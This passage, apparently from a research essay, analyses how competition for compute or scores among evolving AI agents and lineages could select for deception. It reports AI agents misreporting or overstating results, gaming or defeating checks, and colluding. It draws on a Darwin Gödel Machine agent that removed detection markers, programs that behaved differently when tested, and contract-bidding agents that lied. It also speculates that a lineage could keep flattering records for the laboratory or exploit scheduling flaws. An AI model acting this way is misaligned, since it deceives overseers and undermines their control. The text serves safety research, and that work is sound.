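Noisy tests can make this problem worse. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) argues that evolving agents can accumulate only improvements large enough for the test to detect. The median difference between published methods is 3.4 percentage points, which is too small for typical evaluations to detect. Some benchmarks show gains of 10 to 40 points, but the paper's audit of the largest gains on twelve benchmarks attributes most of them to evaluation shortcuts. A noisy competition could therefore reward shortcuts and miss real improvements, because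 a shortcut that works on most tasks at once raises the score a lot, while a real improvement may help with only a few tasks and be lost in the noise.

Breaking the rules can also improve a product. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which compares repeated runs of coding agents, the runs that ranked highest had broken the rules. Some of them had trained on the answers to the evaluation set. They stayed ahead when the researchers tested their results on data from a later year, perhaps because the forbidden data was more recent than the permitted data. A laboratory that selected the top runs would have gotten better predictions, but also agents that ignore instructions.

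*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, applies similar reasoning to tendencies inside a single model. A tendency gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to reinforce it. In the essay's words, "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". For example, if developers are more likely to deploy a model they have praised, a tendency to seek praise will gain influence. If disobeying an instruction earns more reward, training pushes against the obedience the developers wanted.

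According to the essay, selection probably won't determine everything. Many current models probably finish training without trying some tricks that would have earned them more reward, so training never reinforces those tricks. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that this selection model leaves out how AI systems might change their own motivations through reflection.

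### How much depends on Harris's assumptions?

Harris's conclusion depends little on whether the effects of capability and deception on fitness add. If deception instead multiplied the growth factor by 1.3, the four types would have factors of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.56, in the same order as before. As long as more of either trait always increases fitness, fitness is still highest at the top right corner of the rectangle.

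A score with a ceiling is an exception. If no growth factor could exceed 1.3, the two deceptive types would tie, so selection would no longer favour the more capable one. The honest types would still lose, so deception would decide the outcome instead of capability. The result would also change if checks caught and penalised deception often enough that it no longer raised fitness.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming projects, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. *SpecBench* measured cheating by the gap between scores on the visible and hidden tests, although an honest agent that writes poor code would also show a gap.

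Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests. The more capable models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though none eliminated the gap. A laboratory that allocated compute by the visible tests would barely distinguish between these models, even though some built much better software than others. The hidden test results suggest that more capable models engage in less of this kind of deception, contrary to Harris's assumption.

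Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, found a less consistent pattern. They gave nine models 1,532 tasks in two versions, one neutral and one with a temptation to mislead, such as a reward for a high ranking. On tasks that required models to use tools and report the results, more capable models generally misled less when tempted. On coding tasks, they had a weak tendency to mislead more. On long tasks, the rates of misleading were often close to 100%, so capability made little visible difference.

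Some models with similar coding ability also had very different rates of deception, so the two traits can vary somewhat independently. Closely related models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, behaved similarly, as one would expect if deception is partly heritable. However, Anthropic's shared training methods could explain the resemblance, and neither model was competing to design a successor. These experiments don't test whether deceptive programs are better or worse at designing capable successors.

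A negative link between capability and deception isn't necessarily reassuring. Suppose the more capable type in the earlier example can gain only 0.05 from deception, while the less capable type can still gain 0.3. Their growth factors are 1.25 and 1.3, so the less capable type wins. The competition then selects deception at the expense of capability, which is worse for the laboratory than the outcome Harris predicts. If the more capable type can instead gain 0.15, its growth factor is 1.35 and it wins.

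### Eicher's simulation

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies what happens when a test measures alignment imperfectly. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on the test score and another for its true value to the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but has a negative true value.

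In each generation, every model takes a test whose questions activate some of its beliefs. Its score is the average test signal of those beliefs, weighted by how strongly each is activated. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and a setting called β controls how much more likely. True value has no direct effect on reproduction. Eicher ran 50 simulations for each setting.

In the simplest version, children are exact copies of their parents, and the test signal and true value have a correlation of ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

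deceptive share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π

Before selection, the deceptive share was 25% with no correlation between test scores and true values, about 10% with a correlation of 0.8, and zero with a perfect correlation. After selection, it was about 35% with no correlation and still zero with a perfect one. The average test score ended between 0.39 and 0.43 at every correlation, but the average true value ranged from −0.03 to 0.40, so someone who saw only the scores couldn't have told the good outcomes from the bad ones.

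Stronger selection mostly changed how quickly the population settled. Across the range of β, the final deceptive share stayed between 19% and 21%. In this model, a laboratory therefore couldn't reduce deception much just by weakening selection.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three groups: benign beliefs with high scores and high value, neutral beliefs with low scores and slightly positive value, and deceptive beliefs with high scores and negative value. When deceptive beliefs made up 10% of the initial beliefs, their share rose to about 32%, and when they started at 50%, it rose to 55%. Average true value fell to about zero when the three groups started at roughly equal sizes.

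The rise from 0.1 to 0.32 overstates the increase in deception because the two figures measure different things. The first is the share of beliefs drawn from the deceptive group, while the second is the share of all beliefs with a positive test signal and negative value, including some from the other groups. The benign and deceptive groups also have the same average test signal, so selection on the test does little to favor deceptive beliefs over benign ones and mainly removes neutral ones. If the benign and neutral groups each started at 45% and selection removed only the neutral group, the deceptive group would grow from 10% to 18%. Much of the remaining increase probably comes from the broader measure.

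Mutation, which randomly replaces some of a child's beliefs, gave selection new variation to act on. Under strong selection, it raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. True value didn't improve, and with mutation it fell slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083, as selection became stronger.

Eicher also tried changing the tests and evaluators over time. Adaptive tests replace old questions with new ones that target common deceptive beliefs. On their own, they had no significant effect on the score and reduced true value by 0.06 compared with the baseline. Gradually increasing the correlation between the evaluators' test signal and true value reduced the deceptive share by 0.044 and the test score by 0.10. It also raised true value, but this effect was only borderline significant.

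Combining mutation, adaptive tests and improving evaluators gave the best results. True value rose by 0.12 and the deceptive share fell by 0.087, while the test score stayed about the same. Eicher interprets this as synergy between the three changes but did not test them in pairs, so mutation and better evaluators alone might have been enough.

The simulation represents AI models as collections of random numbers, so its percentages aren't forecasts. The simulated models' beliefs can't change in response to a test, and the models don't design their own successors. Mutation is random, while a real AI would make deliberate changes that could help or harm alignment much more. Eicher also improves the evaluators by raising a correlation, but real evaluators would have to find out which beliefs are harmful. The simulation does show that a population can keep high scores while its true value falls,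 even if nothing in it is trying to deceive anyone.

### Traits that competition for compute might favour

The most plausible hypothesis from the same reasoning is that lineages competing for compute would overstate their improvements. If the laboratory relied on each lineage's own reports, a lineage with a true growth factor of 1.1 that reported 1.2 would outgrow a rival that reported its true factor of 1.15. If the two started with equal shares, the first would have about 70% of the compute after 20 rounds.

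Research agents already make many mistakes of this kind. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examines the records of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model or improve the design of computer hardware. Of the results the agents took to be improvements, only 16% in the training experiments and 29% in the hardware experiments beat the best earlier result. Later experiments often built on these supposed improvements anyway. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), models repeatedly reported success despite clear failures, partly because they relied on summary files instead of checking the raw records.

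Some of the misreporting looks more selective. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained without the improper selection. By contrast, the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) dropped attractive claims when the evidence was negative. Some of their subordinate agents misrepresented results five times in total, but a coordinating agent told to double-check the work caught every instance.

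These studies show overstatement that selection could act on, but not that selection produced it, because none of the agents had evolved under competition for compute. *Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer to showing this. It finds that competitive pressure drives deceptive strategies in agents that repeatedly revise themselves. But a lineage that relies on its own false reports will waste compute building on failures, so it should fall behind if the laboratory measures the results independently. The most successful lineage might be one that keeps accurate records for itself and gives the laboratory flattering ones.

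Lineages might also withhold findings from rivals. Suppose two lineages have equal shares of compute and one discovers a method that increases growth by 10% each round. Sharing the method would make both grow faster and leave their shares at 50%, whereas keeping it secret would give the discoverer 72% of the compute after ten rounds. The laboratory would prefer the lineages to share, because the method would then be used on all of its chips.

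The hypothesis that secrecy would evolve so far rests mainly on arithmetic. Harris's model has no communication between lineages, so it can't show whether this would happen. A lineage that shares might receive useful findings in return, and a laboratory could make sharing automatic. AdaEvolve, for example, automatically copies an island's best programs to a neighbouring island. Models could keep findings secret only if they could decide what to record or disclose.

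Competition for compute can also select for resource-seeking. A selection rule that doesn't correct for the compute each lineage used will favour lineages that run more experiments, even wasteful ones. A lineage could also gain by exploiting a fault in the scheduling software or persuading staff to approve extra runs. Selection could favour such behaviour without a general desire for power, by preserving a habit of requesting more compute than a task needs. Strict limits on each lineage's compute would remove much of the advantage, provided the lineage couldn't get around them.

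There is less reason to expect a general preference for successors that resemble their parents. A lineage gains as much compute from a very different successor as from a similar one if both perform equally well. Even Harris's locked copies take over only because they preserve high fitness, and a radical redesign can outgrow them if fitness has no upper limit.

Whether a trait persists depends partly on how reliably models pass it to their successors. If two lineages grow equally fast, and one passes a trait to all of its successors while the other passes it to 90%, only about 35% of the second lineage still has the trait after ten generations. A trait can therefore persist because it leads models to design successors that share it. A model might, for instance, choose training data that gives its successor the same preferences. Good traits can persist this way too. An aligned model that reliably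 builds aligned successors would keep its lineage from gradually losing alignment through redesign, though the lineage would still need enough compute to survive.

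## What happened when simple programs competed for processor time?

The closest completed experiments come from artificial life, a field in which researchers study evolution by running it on computers. In Tierra and Avida, two of its best-known systems, small programs copied themselves using a limited supply of processor time. Programs that got more time, or needed less, left more descendants. The results date mostly from the 1990s and early 2000s. Many of the programs would fit on one page, so the experimenters could trace what evolved down to single instructions.

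### Tierra

Tom Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer whose memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wrote one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. It found its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved an empty block of memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. This took a little over 800 steps of processor time. Random copying errors introduced variation.

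Tierra gave each program a slice of processor time in turn. The length of the slice followed a rule that Ray could adjust:

slice = constant × (program size)ᵖ

If p is 0, all programs get equal slices, which favours short programs because they have less to copy. If p is 1, a program twice as long gets twice the time, so neither short nor long programs have an advantage. Once the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs from the front of a queue. New programs joined at the back and moved forward when they made errors, so the oldest programs and those with the most errors were generally deleted first. Nobody chose which programs reproduced, which makes Tierra an ecosystem scenario, though Ray had written the rules for allocating processor time and deleting programs.

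When the rules favoured short programs, evolution produced them quickly. Ray's companion paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, reports a self-copying program of only 22 instructions that reproduced in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy. Other runs with the same settings got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, even when they ran longer.

Some programs also evolved into parasites, which relied on other programs' code. The first parasites came from a single altered bit, which turned a marker in the middle of a program into the marker for its end. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the copying code. Tierra stopped programs from overwriting one another but let them run one another's code, so the shortened offspring could reproduce by running a neighbour's copying code. Parasites usually appeared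 within the first few million steps, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop.

An arms race followed over about a billion steps:

| Type of program | Length | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | With a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own code, while 45-instruction parasites died out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Alongside resistant hosts, despite their resistance |
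| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own code, and with processor time taken from parasites |
| Social program | 61 | Only next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | By intercepting control as it passed between social programs |

The hyper-parasites are the clearest case of one program taking another's compute. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with those of the hyper-parasite. From then on, the parasite's processor time went into copying the hyper-parasite.

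Ordinary parasites couldn't take over completely. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within reach, so they made errors and died, and the hosts recovered. Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray started one community with 20 sizes of host, and eight remained after 30 million steps. With a parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite's.

One program also exploited the rule for dividing processor time. In a run of 15 billion steps, Ray had tied each program's slice of time to its size, which should have made size irrelevant. But the rule measured size by the memory a program had claimed, not the instructions it contained. One program evolved to have 36 instructions but claim 72 spaces, so it got twice the time. Claiming the extra space increased the steps needed to copy each instruction from five to six, a small increase compared with the doubling of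 its time.

Ray gave the programs no goal and concluded that they "invent their own fitness functions" by adapting to one another. Ray also quoted the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices which set their own criteria might not serve human purposes, because those criteria could diverge from ours.

### Avida

Avida added a goal. Its programs could earn extra processor time by computing logic functions, which brought it closer to a breeder scenario. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (*Nature*, 2003), used it to study how evolution produces a complex ability. They gave each program processor time in proportion to

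program length × product of the rewards it had earned

Programs got extra processor time for computing any of nine functions, each of which took one or two 32-bit strings as input. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings have the same bit and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one built-in logic operation, NAND, which outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU requires at least five NAND operations. Each of the easiest functions multiplied a program's processor time by 2, and this factor doubled with each additional operation a function required, reaching 32 for EQU. A program that computed all nine therefore got 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as an equally long program that computed none.

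Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but compute nothing. It then evolved for roughly 16,000 generations.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried more distinct programs on average, about 21 million compared with 12 million. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection didn't preserve the parts from which EQU could be built. A laboratory that gave compute to lineages only for producing a complete, superior successor might have the same problem, and treat a lineage that was halfway there the same as one that had made no progress.

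Some steps towards EQU lowered fitness. Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at step 111, and 18 of the steps to that point had reduced fitness. The step just before EQU disabled NAND, a rewarded function, and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs had this version, but one of their offspring then gained EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared too, so EQU depended on that mutation in this program.

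Under the reward table, losing NAND halved the line's processor time. The next mutation produced EQU, which multiplied processor time by 32, but also broke another function, AND, which divided it by 4. The line ended up with four times the processor time it had two mutations earlier. A rule that dropped the worst half of the population would probably have deleted the line between the two mutations. But only three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU depended on a harmful mutation in the step just before.

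A much more common problem, seen in 20 of the 23 populations, was that the mutation that produced EQU also removed at least one simpler function. The line that the team traced later regained all nine functions, since selection favoured each of them. Selection wouldn't have favoured regaining a function that went unrewarded. An improvement in an AI model's research ability could damage its alignment in the same way, and if alignment earned no compute, selection wouldn't repair the damage.

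### Programs that behaved differently in the test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolution producing results that researchers hadn't expected. In one, Charles Ofria, a co-author of the 2003 study, wanted to find out how Avida's programs adapt to high mutation rates. To isolate that effect, he tried to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

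Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. These programs passed the test because they appeared not to reproduce, and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

Ofria first responded by giving the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but speeds still rose. The programs now evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and could still benefit afterwards.

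Testing each mutant repeatedly might not have solved this. Ten independent tests would catch 99.9% of programs that used the boost half the time, but 60% of those that used it one time in twenty would still pass. Selection would then favour rarer use. Ofria solved the problem by abandoning the separate test. He tracked copying speeds along each line of descent in the main environment and deleted any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

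Mutation produced some programs that happened to respond differently to the test inputs, and the test deleted their competitors. None of the programs understood that they were being tested or intended to deceive. The same process could lead an AI model to behave well only when people are checking it, without the model ever planning to.

Lehman and colleagues describe similar failures in GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and scores them by the tests they pass. In one project, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and evolution produced programs that slept forever and so used none. In a third case, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave perfect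 marks to that program and all its competitors. A laboratory that saw only the scores could not have told which lineage caused the fault.

The collection can't show how common such failures are, because its organisers picked the most striking stories from 90 submissions. But they think the field's most common kind of surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. In the GenProg cases, researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviour.

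### Core War with a language model

Recent work in this tradition uses language models to write the competing programs. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which short programs share a memory of 8,000 cells. Each surviving program executes one instruction per turn, and a program wins by making its opponents crash. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that organisms must keep adapting just to keep up with their rivals.

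The researchers, at MIT and the company Sakana AI, scored each battle by dividing a fixed total among the survivors:

fitness = sum, over the steps a program survives, of (N ÷ T) × (1 ÷ number of programs still running)

Here N is the number of programs and T is the length of the battle, at most 80,000 steps. If one of two programs destroys the other after 20,000 steps, the winner scores 1.75 and the loser scores 0.25. As in a competition for a fixed supply of chips, one program can gain simply by removing another.

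GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, wrote and edited the programs. In early trials, larger models didn't do significantly better. The system archived the best program of each behavioural type, with types defined by how many parallel processes a program started and how much memory it used. Removing this variety made the search considerably less effective.

In the first experiment, the system evolved a program against each of 294 human-written opponents separately. Programs the model wrote in one attempt beat an average of 1.7% of the human programs. As a group, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of them, but the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9%, because each had specialized against the opponent used to score it.

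In the second experiment, the system instead evolved programs to defeat the champions of earlier rounds, producing one new program per round in each of 96 separate lines. Later programs did better on average against 317 human-written programs that hadn't been part of the search, and one evolved program beat or tied 84.5% of them. Using up to ten earlier champions as opponents, instead of only the latest, cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. In these cycles, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so a line can keep winning without making overall progress.

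This is good evidence that varied, changing tests can produce more general ability. In Core War, winning battles is the real objective, so every new opponent tests it directly. Adaptive tests on their own didn't help in Eicher's simulation, where the tests measured alignment imperfectly and new questions didn't correct that.

The 96 lineages also became more alike in how they performed against opponents, though their code remained just as different. The trend was weak and showed up only across many runs. Still, it suggests that a laboratory could maintain many lineages with different code and get less varied behaviour than it expected.

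Kumar and colleagues had to modify the game's simulator because some of the model's programs exploited flaws in it, for example by producing astronomically large numbers. None of the programs could run outside the simulator. Ray had also confined Tierra's programs to a virtual computer, because he feared that programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses that were hard to eradicate. *OpenLife* (2026) instead gives six language-model agents network access, a means of payment and a budget that serves as their metabolism. The agents earned their first outside income during a run of about twelve weeks.

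### What carries over to AI models

The result that transfers best to AI models is that selection rewards exploiting flaws in a measure, including flaws in the rule that allocates processor time. Ray's 36-instruction program doubled its processor time through such a flaw, without any intelligence. The same thing happens with language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 removed the markers used to detect false tool calls. Of the three ways a population of models can lose alignment, artificial life best supports the one in which misbehaviour raises the score.

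A plausible counterpart to Tierra's parasites is a lineage that copies its rivals' findings instead of doing its own research, much as the parasites did without their own copying code. If copiers and researchers get the same compute for the same score, a copier can use more of its share for other things. This advantage would shrink as copiers became common and there were fewer new findings to copy, so the population would probably end up as a mixture of the two. The laboratory would still get less research from its compute than it would without copiers.

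### What doesn't carry over

Mutation in Tierra and Avida was blind, whereas an AI model can read its code and change many parts of it for a reason. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies evolutionary terms to language models, and its examples of mutation are changes to a model's architecture, training data and feedback training, which are design decisions. In principle, 16 mutations could have turned Avida's ancestor into a program that computed EQU, but the successful populations took between 51 and 721 steps. The researchers wrote a 19-instruction program that computed it. An AI designer could likewise skip the harmful intermediate steps, so those steps give less reason to keep poor performers. The designer could also find a flaw in a test much faster than blind mutation would, or recognise the flaw and report it.

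When a language model rewrites agents, its changes can also tend in one direction without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a population of 20 agents that earn currency by answering arithmetic questions and pay for the text they produce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites their prompts to create new variants. A control removes these incentives and replaces agents at random, so if prompts still change in the same direction across repeated runs, the rewriting must be the cause rather than selection. In Price's equation, this is the effect of redesign. Random mutation is also biased, but a language model's biases could include preferences about how an agent should behave.

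The programs were also small enough for Ofria to work out why copying speeds were rising, and for Lenski and colleagues to disable each instruction in turn to see what it did. Nobody can do this for every weight in a large AI model. Avida's programs could respond only to inputs that had recurred for generations, while a language model may recognise a test it has never seen.

Generations in Avida passed very quickly, whereas 16,000 generations of large models, at one new model a month, would take more than 1,300 years. An advantage of 1% per generation multiplies a lineage's size relative to its rivals about 21,000-fold over 1,000 generations, but only 1.13-fold over 12. Slight advantages that would have decided the outcome in Avida would therefore matter little in competition between large models, where big design changes and luck would matter more. Agent code and prompts resemble Avida more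 closely, because a laboratory can test a new version for a few dollars and run many generations in a week.

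## What happens when AI agents are selected by score?

None of the experiments closest to this question tests the full scenario, in which lineages of models compete for compute over many generations. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, Liu and colleagues define an agent's utility as its expected success rate on tasks, so an agent gains no utility from being safe. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes a search that looks for patterns of success and failure across a whole population of agents before changing one, and reports agents that perform better on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. Experiments that measure safety mostly follow a single agent as it learns.

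Selection and learning can both raise a score while safety falls. A control that replaces agents at random, like the one in the simulated market, can separate the effects of selection from those of learning.

### Selecting the best workflow

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case of selection among variants. The team looked for unintended harm from changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, which is the series of steps in which the agent calls its model. They used AFlow, an existing program that modifies workflows, scores them on programming problems and builds on the promising ones. The search started with a workflow that asked the model Qwen2.5-72B for a single answer, and it ran for 20 rounds. The team then gave requests for harmful software to the starting workflow and the highest scorer. The search had not included such requests.

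The original workflow refused 36.3% of the harmful requests, and the winning workflow refused 5.6%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, although the model's weights hadn't changed.

The winning workflow looked innocuous. It asked for three answers and had the model combine them into one, a common way to get more programming problems right. With harmful requests, the model tended to favor the most detailed answer when combining them, and that was often the most harmful one. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow refused only when all three attempts did, it would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of requests. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match with 5.6% may be a coincidence, but the arithmetic shows how a step that helps with coding can also remove refusals.

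This looks like hitchhiking, since nobody rewarded harmful code and the loss of refusals came along with a useful change. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that evaluation rewards capability over safety whenever the fitness function leaves safety out. The AFlow result fits that claim, but it comes from one search with one model, and Shao and colleagues compared only the first workflow with the last. If the workflows that AFlow rejected also refused less often, the cause would be the rewriting rather than the selection.

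Selection can also reward cheating directly, as when an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by defeating a check.

### Training on the messages that win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) combined selection with learning. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the message the majority chose and discarded the other. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

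The selection here is among messages, and gradient descent then makes the model more likely to write messages like the winners. No model is eliminated or gains compute. The table shows results for the version with comments. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
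| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of these six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often while spreading less disinformation.

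Some of the increases could easily be chance. Each rate covers 1,024 messages, and Llama's misleading sales pitches rose only from about 23 to 27. Qwen's misleading posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is unlikely to be chance. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but its tables show that these figures come from different training methods. The method with the larger sales gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

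Simulated customers may not behave like real ones, but El and Zou also asked people to compare pitches from the trained and untrained Llama. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated result. This shows that training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but not that people reward false claims, since very few of the pitches contained any.

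Which harms increase depends partly on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by personal biographies, the gains in win rate were similar or larger. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populist rhetoric by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

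El and Zou's main comparisons also lack a control model trained on randomly chosen messages. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data is harmless, so some of the increase over the untrained model might have occurred without any competition.

Even a modest advantage in persuasion would matter if a laboratory let judges allocate compute. In sales, the trained Llama won 55.9% of the time, about 1.27 times as often as its untrained rival. If each round multiplied each lineage's compute in proportion to its win rate, the trained lineage would have about 11 times as much as the untrained one after ten rounds.

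### Learning from past rewards

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) studies how agents change when breaking a rule is rewarded. Each agent's prompt contains a record of earlier actions and rewards, and its weights stay fixed during the test. The study involves no selection among variants.

In one experiment, agents could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2 points from their score, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, so the tool was worth using on a hard problem if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The agents first gained experience on easy problems, where they rarely needed the tool, and then attempted hard ones.

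Han and colleagues had trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool. One learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The other learned by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem.

| Model | Tool use at start | After five rounds | Accuracy at start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
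| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| With DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| With GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The training raised tool use at first, but after five rounds the GRPO model used the tool less than the model with no extra training. The paper describes such changes as a tipping point, but the GRPO model's tool use fell fairly steadily, through 41%, 33%, 27% and 22%. Using a coding tool is also a weak stand-in for alignment, because an agent that skips it has learned a bad lesson from easy problems, which is a much milder failure than deceiving someone.

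A second experiment put eight copies of Qwen3-8B in a game where colluding was profitable only if enough agents took part. Each agent started with one unit of capital. In each round, successful colluders gained 20% of their capital, failed colluders lost 20%, and agents that stayed out kept what they had. Every agent could see what the others had done and earned.

With a threshold of four colluders, the collusion rate was 76.8% for the original model, 57.1% after DPO training against collusion and 35.7% after GRPO. The protection then wore off, as early successes encouraged imitation and collusion rose over the three rounds when two or four colluders were enough. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged collusion, and the rate often fell to nearly zero. Han and colleagues used only seven scenarios, so each rate is based on 56 decisions by agents that influenced one another.

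Agents with more capital didn't produce more copies of themselves, so collusion spread only by imitation. If capital had entitled agents to compute, successful colluders would have had about 1.7 times (1.2³) as much compute as abstainers after three rounds, and selection would also have spread collusion. Lineages that share their research records could spread rule-breaking by imitation too, because each could see that it had benefited the others.

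Alignment training did hold in a third experiment. Eight agents negotiated over a number for six rounds, some with the role of raising it and others of lowering it. An agent violated its role if it proposed no change or a change in the wrong direction. The original Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini did this increasingly often. A version of Qwen trained with DPO on 24 scenarios had a consistently low rate of violations in 87 new ones. This may be because an agent had less to gain from abandoning its role than from successful collusion, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

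### Bidding for contracts

The agents in *Evolving Deception* were rewarded for what they claimed about themselves, which makes the study more relevant to lineages that report their own improvements. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities, costs and deadlines, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the bids. After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

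When the instructions didn't mention deception, this review raised GPT-5's win rate from 6% to 48%. The share of its turns containing a false claim rose from 64% to 78%, and it rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for the other five models.

However, each agent revised its instructions only once, and the experiment didn't select among versions. The agents also lied before any revision, with 84% to 94% of single bids, depending on the model, containing at least one falsehood. The experiment therefore shows that agents that already lied began to lie more often, but it can't show what would happen to honest agents over many generations.

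Steering the agents towards honesty had mixed results. Gemini won every contract and deceived in about 40% of its turns, compared with 82% when it reflected without guidance. But its false claims rose from fewer than four per session to more than five, because each deceptive turn contained more of them.

The client could not check a bid against the bidder's real abilities. A laboratory can test a successor itself, which should remove much of the reward for this kind of lie. The danger of such lies is greater when claims are expensive to test, such as how well a training method will work at full scale.

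### When harmless experience makes agents less safe

Agents can become less safe without competing or being rewarded for harm. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up memories from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. With these memories, all seven carried out more of the harmful requests on all three benchmarks. On a test of harmful web browser tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

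Longer prompts can make a model behave differently, so the team ran a control in which extra instructions of the same length replaced the memories. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks at first, 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions. The increase therefore came from the content of the memories, which showed the agent how to carry out tasks and gave it no examples of when to refuse.

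Part of the increase reflects greater competence rather than a greater willingness to do harm. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the memories had corrected the format of the agent's output, so the agent could finish a task it would previously have failed.

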